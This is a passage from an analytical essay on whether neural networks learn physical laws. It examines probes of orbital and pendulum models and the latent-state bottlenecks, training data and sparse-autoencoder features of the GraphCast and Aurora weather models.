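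Training on Othello still helped with other tasks. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict which player had more pieces, its accuracy was 96%, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights. So a network can score poorly on the probe and still have learned something reusable.

### Whether fine-tuning erases the physics

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning changes the network, so a test based on it might destroy what it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbital experiment, froze the trained transformer and fitted a linear probe to predict the force. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw inputs and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network.

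Internò and colleagues also found that, in the deeper blocks, the latent states before and after fine-tuning had little in common. The neurons whose weights changed most became less correlated with the planet's speed and distance, but no less correlated with mass. The researchers attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star always had the mass of the Sun.

This is a serious objection to treating the fine-tuned forces as a record of what the network had learned. It is strongest for the solar-system experiment, because the 9,000 systems in the larger experiment had stars of varied mass. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer on Othello for between 10 and 500 steps, and its scores changed little. If long fine-tuning had erased its knowledge of the board, stopping after 10 steps should have improved the scores.

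The frozen probe has weaknesses too. Its average error was still about 25%, and the formula symbolic regression extracted from it contained another term in distance and stellar mass besides 1/r². Internò and colleagues also chose the layer to probe by its performance on the same 50 test sets, which probably inflates the score slightly.

The two results are compatible because they concern different degrees of internalisation. Much of the force could be read from the original network, but the network did not generalise from it when it learned a new task. If a few thousand training steps on forces can erase a representation of force, that representation had little influence on how the network learned.

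In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tried to improve similar transformers by training one to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, as well as its next position. Across three training runs, its average squared position error in long forecasts was 0.14 AU², compared with 1.08 AU² for the ordinary network, although the ordinary network's results varied widely between runs. A control network trained to output a quantity that is not conserved did worse on average over five runs, but did better than the angular-momentum network in two of them. The benefit may therefore come partly from the extra training signal rather than from conservation.

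In Christou and colleagues' experiments, networks that forecast more accurately did not always follow physical laws more closely. Adding a component that calculates how bodies move relative to each other cut one version's position error from 0.20 to 0.06 AU² but made its angular momentum drift more. They then fine-tuned their networks on 25 force measurements per orbit and scored the direction of the predicted force from −1 (opposite) to 1 (exact). The ordinary transformer averaged 0.34, and the best of nine versions reached only 0.54.

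### Coarse coordinates and noisy histories

The original transformer may have failed for a more basic reason. Liu and colleagues point out that dividing space into cells removes the information that neighbouring cells are close together. Each cell starts with a random list of 768 numbers, called its embedding, so the network must learn the geometry from the data.

They tried to read each cell's coordinate from its embedding in the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released, using a linear probe. The R² was about 0.86. For cells spread evenly over 100 AU, that corresponds to a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. The points of a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds.

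Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker" because calculating gravity requires accurate distances. But the network's predictions were accurate to about the size of a cell, so it must have encoded positions in some other form well enough for forecasting. A bad linear map shows that distance was not conveniently available to the network, though a nonlinear calculation might still recover it.

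To find out when a good map forms, they trained small transformers on sine waves with different vocabulary sizes V (the number of cells) and numbers of training tokens D. The unexplained part of the coordinate followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Halving the number of cells reduces the unexplained part by a factor of about 2.5, while doubling the data reduces it by a factor of about 2.2. In larger tests with 7,000 cells, adding data eventually brought much smaller gains. Using only 128 cells greatly improved the map, but cells that are too large make the predictions coarse.

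A network can avoid this trade-off by working with continuous coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had found that cells worked better, but Liu and colleagues tuned both methods and added training noise to keep small errors from growing. With these changes, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts at every amount of data they tried.

### Kepler with a long history, Newton with a short one

Repairing the coordinates was not enough to produce a Newtonian network. In Liu and colleagues' simulations of planets around a fixed sun, the force could be decoded almost perfectly only when the network was given a history of two positions, and the ellipse only when it was given a long history. With two positions, R² was about 0.999 for both components of the force and for its strength.

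The probes recovered the ellipse's long and short axes and a vector that gives its orientation and elongation. Networks with intermediate history lengths gave intermediate results. The long-history networks were less Newtonian but made smaller forecasting errors.

This is evidence against the compression argument's inference that a network that predicts accurately has learned the law. Someone choosing between these networks by forecasting error would pick the one that fits ellipses. Its description is also compact, and the data give no evidence against it because every simulated planet follows an ellipse. If a second large planet or a rocket engine distorted the orbit, the force would be more useful for predicting the motion.

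Liu and colleagues attribute the better forecasts to the ellipse's robustness to noise, which a rough calculation makes plausible. In their units, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves at speed 1. The noise level that worked best in training gives each position an error of about 0.1. With that much noise, a speed estimated from two positions 0.2 time units apart has an error of about 0.7. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out most of the noise.

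A short history can be enough to calculate the ellipse. Two exact positions and the time between them generally determine the orbit, but the calculation is harder than fitting a curve through many points.

### What two positions already imply

A simpler explanation could account for part of the Newtonian result. The following argument is the present author's own and does not appear in Liu and colleagues' paper. Let r(t) be the planet's position, a its acceleration, and Δt the time between observations. For short intervals,

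r(t+Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t−Δt) ≈ aΔt².

The left side is the planet's displacement over the next interval minus its displacement over the last one. This difference is the change in velocity multiplied by Δt, and the change in velocity is roughly aΔt. For a planet of unit mass, the acceleration equals the force.

The network receives the positions r(t) and r(t−Δt) and must predict r(t+Δt). If one latent state encodes all three positions linearly, a linear probe can obtain the force components by computing [r(t+Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t−Δt)]/Δt². An accurate two-position predictor therefore almost has to encode the force components linearly, although it could discard one of the inputs before it completes the prediction.

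Liu and colleagues' data has a time spacing of Δt = 0.2. At that spacing, the formula gives an acceleration of 0.997 instead of 1 for a circular orbit of radius 1. Dividing by Δt² multiplies any error in the predicted position by 25. If the force components vary by about 1, an R² of 0.999 allows errors of about 0.03, so the predicted position must be accurate to roughly 0.001. The high score for the components is therefore mainly evidence that the network predicts one step ahead very accurately.

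An even simpler system shows how little such a score can mean. As *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) notes, the next position of a mass on a spring is an exact weighted sum of its last two. Without friction,

x(t+Δt) = 2cos(ωΔt)x(t) − x(t−Δt),

where ω is 2π times the frequency. The spring's force is proportional to x(t), so a probe would recover it perfectly from the raw input.

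The argument does not explain the near-perfect score for the strength of the planetary force. Liu and colleagues gave their orbits random orientations, so every configuration is as likely as its 180-degree rotation. This rotation reverses the sign of every weighted sum of positions but leaves the strength of the force unchanged. No such sum can track the strength at all, so the network must have calculated some nonlinear function of distance. For the same reason, weighted sums of positions cannot explain why the axes of the ellipse are readable from the long-history network.

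The formula also fails for fast, close passes. The tightest and most elongated orbits in the data bring the planet within 0.1 units of the sun, where aΔt² equals 4. The left side of the formula cannot be that large, because the whole orbit is only 1 unit long. The force scores may therefore be better than the formula alone would produce.

The strength of the force is the more interesting result, but accurate prediction largely requires it too. The sun's pull is the same in all of Liu and colleagues' simulations, so the acceleration depends only on position. A network that predicts well from two positions has to approximately reproduce that acceleration throughout its training range, which it could do with either a formula or something like a table. Comparing it with an untrained network would help to interpret the probe, since enough random nonlinear functions of position can also approximate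 1/r².

The lower force score with 100 positions is compatible with the argument, because that network can compute the next position from the ellipse and does not need to keep the previous position.

The same arithmetic suggests why two positions would not have fixed the original transformer. In a week, gravity moves the Earth about 0.0145 AU from where its last two positions would put it without acceleration. That is about one cell, since the cells were 0.0143 AU wide. For Jupiter the shift is less than a twentieth of a cell. The stars also had different masses, which the network did not receive and could only infer from a longer history. Liu and colleagues therefore succeeded on an easier problem. The formula also does not readily explain the force that Internò and colleagues read from their frozen transformer, because that transformer worked with coarse cells and a long history.

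### A network with mechanics built in

A network can recover gravitation much more convincingly when its designers supply more of the physics. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a graph network on 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons), using 30 years of positions and velocities from NASA's Horizons system at half-hour intervals.

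For each pair of bodies, a small neural network turns their separation into a three-number vector that serves as a force. As in Cranmer and colleagues' graph networks, the model adds up the vectors acting on each body. It then divides the total by an adjustable number for that body to get its acceleration, as in Newton's second law. The vectors for the two bodies in a pair are equal and opposite, as his third law requires. Lemos and colleagues trained the model on the true accelerations, randomly rotating the solar system so that no direction was special.

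Lemos and colleagues then applied symbolic regression to the neural network's function for the force between two bodies. Among more than 100 million candidate formulas, the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity had the form of Newton's law of gravitation. The masses fitted with the neural force function had an average error of about 9%, which fell to 1.6% after they replaced the function with the formula and fitted the masses again. The masses of bodies that barely affect others remained the least certain, because the accelerations contain little information about them.

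The network did recover the force law, but it did not have to discover that forces exist, that they add, or how force and mass determine acceleration. It only had to find the masses and how the force depends on distance. Lemos and colleagues say that the recovery was possible only with such assumptions.

The pressure towards a short description also came from the symbolic regression, which scores formulas for simplicity, not from the network's training. The network's own force function was less accurate than the formula extracted from it, and its simulated orbits drifted from the true ones after several months. Lemos and colleagues expect the formula to work at any scale, but the network to work only on inputs like its training data. Although much of mechanics was built into it, the network alone did not reach the strongest grade of internalisation.

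### Correcting an energy that drifts

The force results above all depend on probes or further training. Another approach is to find a physical quantity that a network's own predictions nearly preserve, and then check whether preserving it more closely improves the forecast. Bao, an independent researcher, published such a test in August 2026 in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*. He trained DreamerV3, a published video-prediction network, on 204 short videos of a frictionless pendulum without giving it the angle, velocity or energy.

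Bao searched the latent states for a quantity C that stays constant during each swing but differs between swings. For every candidate, he calculated

(average variance of C within a trajectory) / (total variance of C),

which is zero for a perfectly conserved quantity. The candidates were polynomials in the 12 directions along which the latent states varied most. To choose among the best, he also used the network's own next-step predictions, and he compared the result with the true energy only afterwards.

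In three separately trained networks, the recovered quantity correlated with the energy at 0.967 to 0.975. In six untrained networks, the correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.91, so a high correlation alone was weak evidence of learning. A pendulum with friction, whose energy is not conserved, was a better control. In networks trained on that system, the search found no comparable quantity, and the correlations were below 0.1.

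The recovered quantity stayed nearly constant while the frictionless networks received real frames, but drifted when they predicted many steps from their own output. At each predicted step, Bao therefore moved the latent state z a little way back towards the starting value C₀:

z ← z − α(C(z) − C₀)∇C(z)/|∇C(z)|².

Here ∇C is the direction in which C rises fastest, and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0.4, the highest value he tried, the error over 50 predicted frames fell by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three networks. When he held random polynomials constant instead, the median change was a 54% increase in error.

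The improvement is small, and the comparison with random polynomials is less demanding than it looks, because most random quantities change as a pendulum swings and holding them constant should make the forecast worse. In one of the three networks, the best random polynomial reduced the error by 21.9%, far more than the energy-like quantity did. Bao also used the same 52 trajectories both to find C and to test the correction.

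Still, the correction improved all three networks without any retraining, which is modest evidence that drift in this quantity contributes to their errors. It also suggests that the networks encoded something close to the pendulum's energy, but that their rule for stepping from one state to the next did not fully conserve it, a distinction that is easy to miss with a probe.

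## What an AI weather model compresses

The networks trained on orbits and pendulums mostly predicted a handful of numbers, whereas a global weather model predicts tens or hundreds of millions at every step. People often describe such a model as squeezing these numbers through a bottleneck. Richards reviews five such models in *Foundational Deep Learning Models for Global Weather Forecasting* and writes that their encoders turn the input into "lower-dimensional latent representations". We can check this description for two of them, GraphCast and Microsoft's Aurora, using their published layer sizes.

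### One forecast step

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes the weather on a grid of 721 × 1,440 points. Each point has 227 variables: five for the surface and six, including temperature, humidity and wind, at each of 37 pressure levels. One forecast step has five parts.

1. Input. For every grid point, GraphCast receives the two latest states, six hours apart. It also receives the incoming sunlight, the time of day and year, and fixed facts such as latitude and elevation. This makes 474 numbers per point.
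2. Encoder. A small network turns each point's 474 numbers into 512. Then 40,962 mesh nodes, spread evenly over the globe, collect messages from the grid points near them. Each node stores the result as 512 numbers.
3. Processor. In each of 16 blocks, connected mesh nodes exchange messages and add a correction to their numbers. Some connections are short and others span thousands of kilometres.
4. Decoder. Each grid point combines its own 512 numbers with messages from the three mesh nodes around it, and outputs the expected change in its 227 variables.
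5. Feedback. GraphCast adds the change to the latest state. The forecast and the latest state then become the next input, and 40 steps make a ten-day forecast.

GraphCast discards its latent state after every step, so only the weather variables carry over to the next one. Lam and colleagues chose those variables, which include most of the variables physicists use to describe the atmosphere's state. A weather model like GraphCast therefore receives most of the state directly, whereas Chen and colleagues' networks had to extract a pendulum's state from pixels.

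### GraphCast's narrow mesh

One weather state contains 227 × 721 × 1,440 = 235,680,480 numbers. The mesh nodes hold 40,962 × 512 = 20,972,544 numbers, or about one for every 11 in a state and one for every 22 in the two input states combined. On average, a mesh node summarises about 25 grid points.

This is a reduction, but the mesh is still far wider than the latent layers in the pendulum experiments. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, cite rough estimates that the large-scale atmosphere's long-term behaviour occupies only 20 to 50 dimensions. They treat these as lower bounds and expect the true number to be much larger, but the mesh has about 400,000 times as many variables as the higher estimate.

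Information can also reach the forecast without passing through the mesh. GraphCast sends the 512 numbers at each grid point directly to the decoder. That is about 532 million numbers in total, more than the 492 million in the full input. GraphCast also adds the decoder's output to the latest state, so the decoder does not have to reproduce the current weather.

The mesh therefore mainly limits the information that reaches a grid point from elsewhere. When sunrise is about to warm the air over Lisbon, for example, the model can predict much of the change from the time and incoming sunlight stored at Lisbon's own grid point. But information about cold air arriving from the Atlantic has to cross the mesh. A weaker compression argument may still apply, since each node has to summarise its region in a form that helps predict the weather nearby, but this does not require the node to hold a minimal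 description of the atmosphere.

### Aurora's wide latent state

*A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024) describes Aurora, which has 1.3 billion parameters and also takes two states as input. According to *Can Deep Neural Networks Improve Compression of Very Large Scientific Data?* (2026), Aurora predicts four surface variables, plus five atmospheric variables on each of 13 pressure levels, for a total of 69 numbers per grid point. A grid of 720 × 1,440 points, which divides evenly into Aurora's patches, has about 72 million numbers per state, or 143 million for two states.

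Aurora's encoder cuts the grid into patches of 4 × 4 points. It combines the 13 pressure levels above each patch into three latent levels of 512 numbers, and gives the surface a fourth. Leaving aside fixed maps such as land and sea, the sizes for one patch are:

- atmosphere: 5 variables × 13 levels × 2 times × 16 points = 2,080 numbers, reduced to 1,536;
- surface: 4 variables × 2 times × 16 points = 128 numbers, expanded to 512.

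Aurora's encoder reduces the total from 2,208 numbers per patch to 2,048, so the first latent state contains about 133 million numbers over all 64,800 patches. That is only 7% fewer than the two input states contain, and nearly twice as many as the state Aurora has to predict. Since two states six hours apart largely repeat each other, the reduction probably discards little information. Richards's description is therefore barely true of Aurora's encoder.

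The sources disagree on the number of latent levels. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) calls this step "vertical compression" but gives eight as the typical number, which would make the latent state wider than the two inputs. The table of default settings in *Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather Foundation Models* (2025) lists four, as do Bodnar and colleagues.

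Aurora's latent state does shrink deeper in the network. Its processor merges neighbouring patches twice, and each merge leaves a quarter as many positions but doubles how many numbers each position holds. If the four levels stay separate, the latent state shrinks from 133 million numbers to 66 million and then to 33 million, a little under half the size of one weather state.

However, skip connections carry information around these narrower layers by copying the output of an early layer directly to a later one. Beylich and colleagues examined Aurora's released code and found that the model adds the output of its first six blocks to the input of the final stage, and also places it alongside that stage's output. Half of the decoder's input therefore comes from a layer of 133 million numbers without passing through anything narrower. When they mapped intermediate states directly to the final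 one and ignored these connections, the decoded weather became less consistent.

A layer limits the whole network only if every path from input to forecast passes through it. At Aurora's deepest stage, 33 million numbers pass through the narrow layer and another 133 million go around it. The narrowest point that all paths share is the first latent state, which is hardly a bottleneck. GraphCast's mesh is narrower, but the paths around it are wider than the input.

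### Few parameters and a short history

The number of parameters is a much tighter limit. Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on the years 1979 to 2017. At six-hour intervals, those years contain 56,980 weather states, or about 13.4 trillion numbers, which is 366,000 for every parameter. Even a single state contains more than six numbers per parameter. By my calculation, training used each starting time about 170 times on average, which gave the network ample opportunity to memorise the weather, but it had too few parameters to store it.

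Aurora has about as many parameters as there are numbers in 18 of its states. The same 39 years of data, at Aurora's 69 variables per point, would supply about 3,100 numbers per parameter. The true ratio is probably higher, because Aurora was also trained on data from several other sources.

These ratios exaggerate the pressure to compress, because neighbouring places and successive hours have similar weather. The networks also apply the same weights all over the globe, which favours a single rule over separate regional ones even before training. However, both networks receive information about location and can vary the rule from place to place.

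Bodnar and colleagues also trained smaller versions of Aurora, down to 117 million parameters. Performance on validation data improved by about 6% for every tenfold increase in size. A tighter limit on parameters therefore did not produce better forecasts, although this comparison does not directly test whether the models learned physics.

Both models also take a short history as input. Lam and colleagues found that two states worked better than one, and that a third did not help enough to justify the extra memory. This resembles the orbital network that received two positions and encoded the force. But that network had to derive velocity from positions, whereas a weather state already includes the wind.

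| Limit | GraphCast | Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Latent variables | 21 million on the mesh (9% of one state), with wider paths around it | 133 million on every path (186% of one state) |
| Noise added to limit the latent state | None described | None described |
| Training numbers per parameter | About 366,000 | Probably more than 3,100 |
| Input history | Two states | Two states |

Anyone arguing about the bottleneck of a weather model therefore has to specify which limit they mean. Both models have a severe shortage of parameters, but this restricts the rules a network can store, not the details it can pass on about today's weather. The theory of minimal sufficient statistics concerns those details, so it gives little reason to expect a minimal latent state in either model. The results of the pendulum experiments with narrow layers don't easily apply to these models either.

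### Training data shaped by equations

The ERA5 reanalysis, the usual training dataset, creates another problem for the argument. Satellites, balloons and weather stations do not measure every variable at every grid point, so ERA5 fills the gaps with the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. According to Lam and colleagues, ERA5 uses a 2016 version of IFS.

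ERA5 groups observations into twelve-hour windows. For each window, it adjusts the starting point of an IFS run until the run fits the observations as well as possible. Two of GraphCast's four six-hour steps in each day fall within a single window, so on those steps it learns to reproduce something close to a short IFS forecast. This is especially clear for vertical wind, because instruments rarely measure it directly and ERA5's values come mostly from the IFS.

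A network could therefore learn a relationship between wind and pressure that IFS's equations imposed on the data. This makes the compression argument's first premise more plausible, since equations did help to generate the data. But they are IFS's equations, with its approximations and errors. Lam and colleagues left rainfall out of their evaluation because ERA5's rainfall has known biases, and a network that fitted ERA5 perfectly would reproduce those biases.

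Aurora's training data depend even more on equations. Besides reanalyses, Bodnar and colleagues trained it on physics-based forecasts and climate simulations, which are not corrected with observations once they are running. It would be misleading to say that Aurora learned its physics from observations alone.

Aurora does more than copy IFS. Bodnar and colleagues compared both models' forecasts with wind and temperature measurements from more than 13,000 weather stations, and Aurora had smaller errors at every lead time up to ten days. A model that only imitated IFS would be unlikely to match independent measurements better than IFS does. The comparison used squared error, though, which can favour a smoother forecast even when it looks less like real weather.

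### Forecasts that average possible futures

Suppose a storm will hit either town A or town B, with equal probability. The wind will be 30 metres per second in the town it hits and 10 in the other. A forecast of 30 in town A and 10 in town B is right half the time and wrong by 20 in both towns the other half, so its mean squared error is 200. A forecast of 20 in both towns is always wrong by 10, so its mean squared error is 100. The second forecast scores better, even though the wind cannot be 20 in both towns.

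More generally, for an uncertain outcome Y and a forecast f,

mean of (Y − f)² = variance of Y + (mean of Y − f)².

Expected squared error is lowest when the forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. GraphCast is trained on squared error, so its training rewards smooth forecasts wherever the details are unpredictable. Lam and colleagues found that training on more forecast steps made forecasts at longer lead times more accurate but also blurrier.

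Aurora's training uses absolute error, which favours the median. In the two-town example, the sharp and blurred forecasts tie. With three equally likely towns, the forecast with the lowest expected error is 10 everywhere, which leaves out the storm.

An experiment that Garg and colleagues cite suggests that the training objective, rather than the mesh, causes GraphCast's missing detail. Changing only GraphCast's measure of error improved its effective resolution, the size of the smallest features it represents realistically, from 1,250 to 160 kilometres. Averaging may not explain all the smoothing in other models. Richards describes a study in which forecasts from Pangu-Weather, another AI weather model, contained even less energy than the average of many physics-based forecasts and had a different structure.

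Smoothing accounts for little of GraphCast's advantage over the physics-based forecast. Lam and colleagues blurred each forecast by the amount that minimised its error. GraphCast still had smaller errors on 88.0% of 1,380 combinations of variable, level and lead time, compared with 90.3% before blurring.

But smoothing complicates tests of physical understanding. Kinetic energy depends on the square of the wind speed, so averaging removes some of it. The two possible winds at town A have an average square of 500, while the square of their average is 400. A network could represent each possible storm correctly and still produce a forecast with too little energy. Averaging preserves some other relationships. On large scales away from the equator, the wind is roughly proportional to the pressure gradient, and an average of states that obey this rule obeys it too. A blurred forecast can therefore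 pass a test of this rule without describing any weather that could occur.

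## What is found inside weather models

The layer sizes of GraphCast and Aurora limit what the models can represent but don't show what they have learned. To find out, researchers have used sparse autoencoders to look for features, trained probes, and decoded intermediate latent states into weather maps.

### A dictionary of features for GraphCast

MacMillan and Ouellette ran GraphCast for one six-hour step from each ERA5 state over 40 years and recorded its latent state after the eighth of its sixteen processing blocks. This gave them 2.39 billion lists of 512 numbers, one for each mesh node at each time. They trained sparse autoencoders of several sizes on these lists. The one they studied most closely has 4,096 features, of which at most 32 are active at any node.

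Many of the features look meaningful on a map. One is active over deserts in the early morning, another over rainforests during the day, and another along the band of heavy rain near the equator. MacMillan and Ouellette tested these impressions with a dataset in which people had outlined tropical cyclones and other extreme weather. For each feature, they fitted a probe that predicts from that feature alone whether a node lies inside a cyclone.

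They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged nodes that really are in a cyclone) and recall R (the share of cyclone nodes that the probe flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The best feature scored 0.48 on the years 2019 to 2021. At a typical time, about four nodes on the whole mesh had a cyclone label, or about one in 10,000, so a probe that flagged four nodes and got two right would score 0.5. The feature was active in every major ocean basin where cyclones form, and it followed individual storms such as Hurricane Ida in 2021.

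The best single neuron (one of the 512 numbers) scored only 0.01. The sparse autoencoder is therefore a useful tool, but this gap is little evidence of how much information about cyclones GraphCast contains. If the signal were spread across fifty neurons, no single neuron would score well, yet an ordinary probe that weighted all 512 might find it easily. For atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of water vapour), a single neuron scored 0.30 and beat one of the sparse autoencoders.

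MacMillan and Ouellette found no good feature for atmospheric blocking, in which a high-pressure system stays in place and diverts the weather around it. The best score was 0.1. However, a block is defined by lasting for days, and GraphCast's latent state comes from two moments six hours apart. Its forecasts may not require a specific feature for blocking.

### Sea ice and the untrained network

Two of the features rise and fall with the extent of sea ice, one in the Arctic and one in the Antarctic. GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that it infers the ice from other variables. They add that they have shown only a correlation.

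The correlation has at least two simpler explanations. GraphCast receives the time of year and each point's latitude, and sea ice follows a similar cycle every year. A feature that combined "late winter" with "far north" would match the ice record closely without representing ice. GraphCast also receives the air temperature near the surface, which is usually much lower over ice than over open water. A feature based on temperature would involve a real inference about the ice, though a fairly easy one.

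One could separate these explanations by subtracting the average seasonal cycle from both the feature and the ice record and comparing what is left. For example, Arctic sea ice shrank to a record low in September 2012, which a feature based on the calendar would miss. Without such a test, I don't think the result quite reaches even the weakest grade of internalisation, because we may be reading out the season rather than the ice.

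The season is also prominent in Aurora. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* examines latent states from the small version of the model over the United States in 2005. The direction of greatest variation accounted for 24% of the variance and separated winter from summer. The latent states for seventeen stormy days overlapped with those for thirty calm ones. The sample was small, though, and the analysis summarised each latent state over the whole country, which would dilute the signal of a compact storm.

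To find out which features come from training, MacMillan and Ouellette trained another sparse autoencoder on a version of GraphCast with random weights, which still passes on much of its input. The untrained network's features mostly marked particular regions of the globe, while the trained network's features looked much more like weather.

But MacMillan and Ouellette made this comparison by eye, using the 20 most active features from each network, and did not score the untrained network's features on cyclones. A cyclone's strong winds and low pressure stand out in the raw data, so the untrained network could score well above zero. Such baselines can be high: one of Bao's untrained pendulum networks yielded a quantity that correlated with the energy at 0.91. The cyclone feature meets the "readable" grade, but it is unknown how much of its score is due to training.

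### Dictionaries that differ

Sparse autoencoders start from random weights, so two trained on the same latent states can learn different features. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters for cyclones. The team, which is not the Liu and colleagues who trained networks on orbits, trained five sparse autoencoders on each of GraphCast's sixteen blocks and compared the features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. Their F1 score measures the overlap between the nodes where a feature is active and the area of strong winds.

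At the eighth block, the best feature's typical score ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 across the five dictionaries, and its lead over the second-best feature ranged from 0.027 to 0.308. In one dictionary, the feature that best matched the cyclones' positions was not the one that best matched their pressure patterns. MacMillan and Ouellette therefore found one of several possible ways to divide up the same information, so it is misleading to treat "the cyclone feature" as a fixed part of GraphCast.

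The general arrangement was more stable than the individual features. To describe it, Liu and colleagues calculated how many features effectively share a given kind of information:

N = 1 / Σ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total score. If ten features contribute equally and the rest nothing, N is 10. In their main dictionary, N was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for the pressure pattern and 703 for intensity. Information about position is thus concentrated in relatively few features. The figure for intensity is harder to interpret, because a feature earned credit if its activation came closer to the storm's intensity than zero did. A feature with the same moderate activation in every storm could pass.

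The best feature was also better at marking mature storms than young ones. During Hurricane Dorian in 2019, it was weak and patchy at first, reached an F1 of 0.846 when the storm was very intense, and faded before the storm did.

In the first seven blocks, the best feature overlapped the cyclone's position six hours later no better than its current position. From the eighth block on, it overlapped the later position better. GraphCast has to predict six hours ahead, so this change would be expected if the blocks gradually move the storm along its path. The shift is small, since a storm moving at 5 metres per second covers 108 kilometres in six hours, roughly the distance between neighbouring mesh nodes.

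These results are much stronger evidence that cyclone position is readable than a single dictionary could provide, but they don't show that the position is used. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that although their features correspond to cyclones, only an intervention could show that GraphCast relies on them.

The type of sparse autoencoder matters too. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026) used a design called KAN-SAE to study SONNY, a smaller weather model. KAN-SAE learns a separate curve for each feature, so one feature can switch on sharply at a threshold while another rises gradually. An ordinary sparse autoencoder applies the same simple rule to every feature, such as setting negative values to zero.

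Cheon reports that 975 of the 1,024 features in KAN-SAE were live, compared with 566 in an ordinary sparse autoencoder of the same size. I would not put much weight on this comparison, because KAN-SAE's features counted as live if their learned curve was tall enough, whereas the usual test is whether a feature ever activates. The ordinary autoencoder also reconstructed the latent states slightly better, accounting for 86.6% of their variance, compared with 84.2% for KAN-SAE.

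In Cheon's case studies, KAN-SAE had a feature centred within 2 degrees of the European heatwave of June 2019, while the ordinary dictionary's best match was 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. Both dictionaries had a feature within 3 degrees of Typhoon Mangkhut. So when a dictionary lacks a phenomenon, as MacMillan and Ouellette's lacked blocking, the model may still represent it in a form that the dictionary cannot capture.

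### Strengthening and weakening storms

To test whether GraphCast uses its cyclone feature, MacMillan and Ouellette changed the feature and observed the effect on the forecast. They started from 28 August 2021, when Hurricane Ida was rapidly intensifying, and ran GraphCast for 40 steps, or ten days. At every step, they multiplied the feature's activation after the eighth block by 1 + γ. They did not change the other features or the part of the latent state that the sparse autoencoder could not reconstruct.

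Positive values of γ strengthened the hurricane and negative values weakened it, with strength rising consistently across all seven settings from −0.5 to 0.5. The storm kept roughly the same path and died away over land. Only the largest increase, γ = 0.5, produced a runaway storm that could not occur in a real atmosphere. The other cyclones tested responded similarly.

They then checked the altered forecasts against three physical relationships. Hydrostatic balance links the vertical spacing of pressure levels to the air's temperature. Conservation of mass requires air that flows together horizontally to move up or down. Both held about as well as could be expected, except under the strongest changes. The third relationship, gradient wind balance, is specific to rotating storms:

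g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv.

Here Z is the height of a pressure surface, r is the distance from the eye, v is the speed of the wind around the eye, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and f is a number that depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward force from the pressure gradient, and the right side is the outward centrifugal force plus the Coriolis force.

MacMillan and Ouellette calculated the wind from the forecast's pressure field and compared it with the forecast's own wind. This is a fairly demanding check because wind and pressure have to change by different percentages. At 100 kilometres from the eye and Ida's latitude, raising the wind from 40 to 44 metres per second (10%) requires a pressure gradient about 19% steeper. The two winds agreed well for moderate changes to the feature.

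The experiment reaches the second grade of internalisation, since GraphCast's forecast of the storm depends on this direction in its latent state. It is much weaker evidence that GraphCast contains the law of gradient wind balance. Every strong storm in the training data approximately obeys that law, so a network that interpolated between weak and strong storms would also produce storms that approximately obey it. MacMillan and Ouellette also note that the eight blocks after the intervention may have corrected an inconsistent latent state.

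They did not report the effect of changing unrelated features by the same amount. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, added such controls, using the same dictionary and seven rapidly intensifying cyclones. They chose one feature associated with convection (rising moist air) and one associated with low-level vorticity (the spin of the air near the surface). Wherever a feature near a storm was above its usual value for that place and season, they reduced it to that value. This reduced the depth of the forecast storms by a median of 2.5 hectopascals for convection and 3.0 for vorticity. Doing the same to features that were active equally often worldwide changed the depth by less than 0.1 hectopascals.

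That control is weaker than it looks, because a feature unrelated to storms has little excess activity near a storm to remove. Gu and Last also used random changes of equal size as a control, but these can push a network into states it would never normally reach. Even so, the results extend the evidence of use from one feature to three.

Gu and Last also tried amplifying the features, since GraphCast tends to make rapidly intensifying storms too weak. Amplifying the convection feature cut the error in central pressure by a median of 51%, but only when they chose the best strength for each storm after seeing the storm's actual central pressure. When they chose the strength using only the other six storms, the median error was 7.4 hectopascals, worse than the unmodified forecast's 6.4. Amplifying the vorticity feature lowered the error to 2.5, but simply correcting the forecast by the average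 error from the other six storms lowered it to 2.3.

This comparison suggests that the gains in accuracy are weak evidence of what the features mean. If a model makes every storm too weak, almost anything that deepens storms by about the right amount will improve its accuracy. Gu and Last also measured error against ERA5, whose lowest pressures for these seven storms are more than 40 hectopascals higher than the best measurements, so even a forecast that matched ERA5 would show storms much weaker than the real ones.

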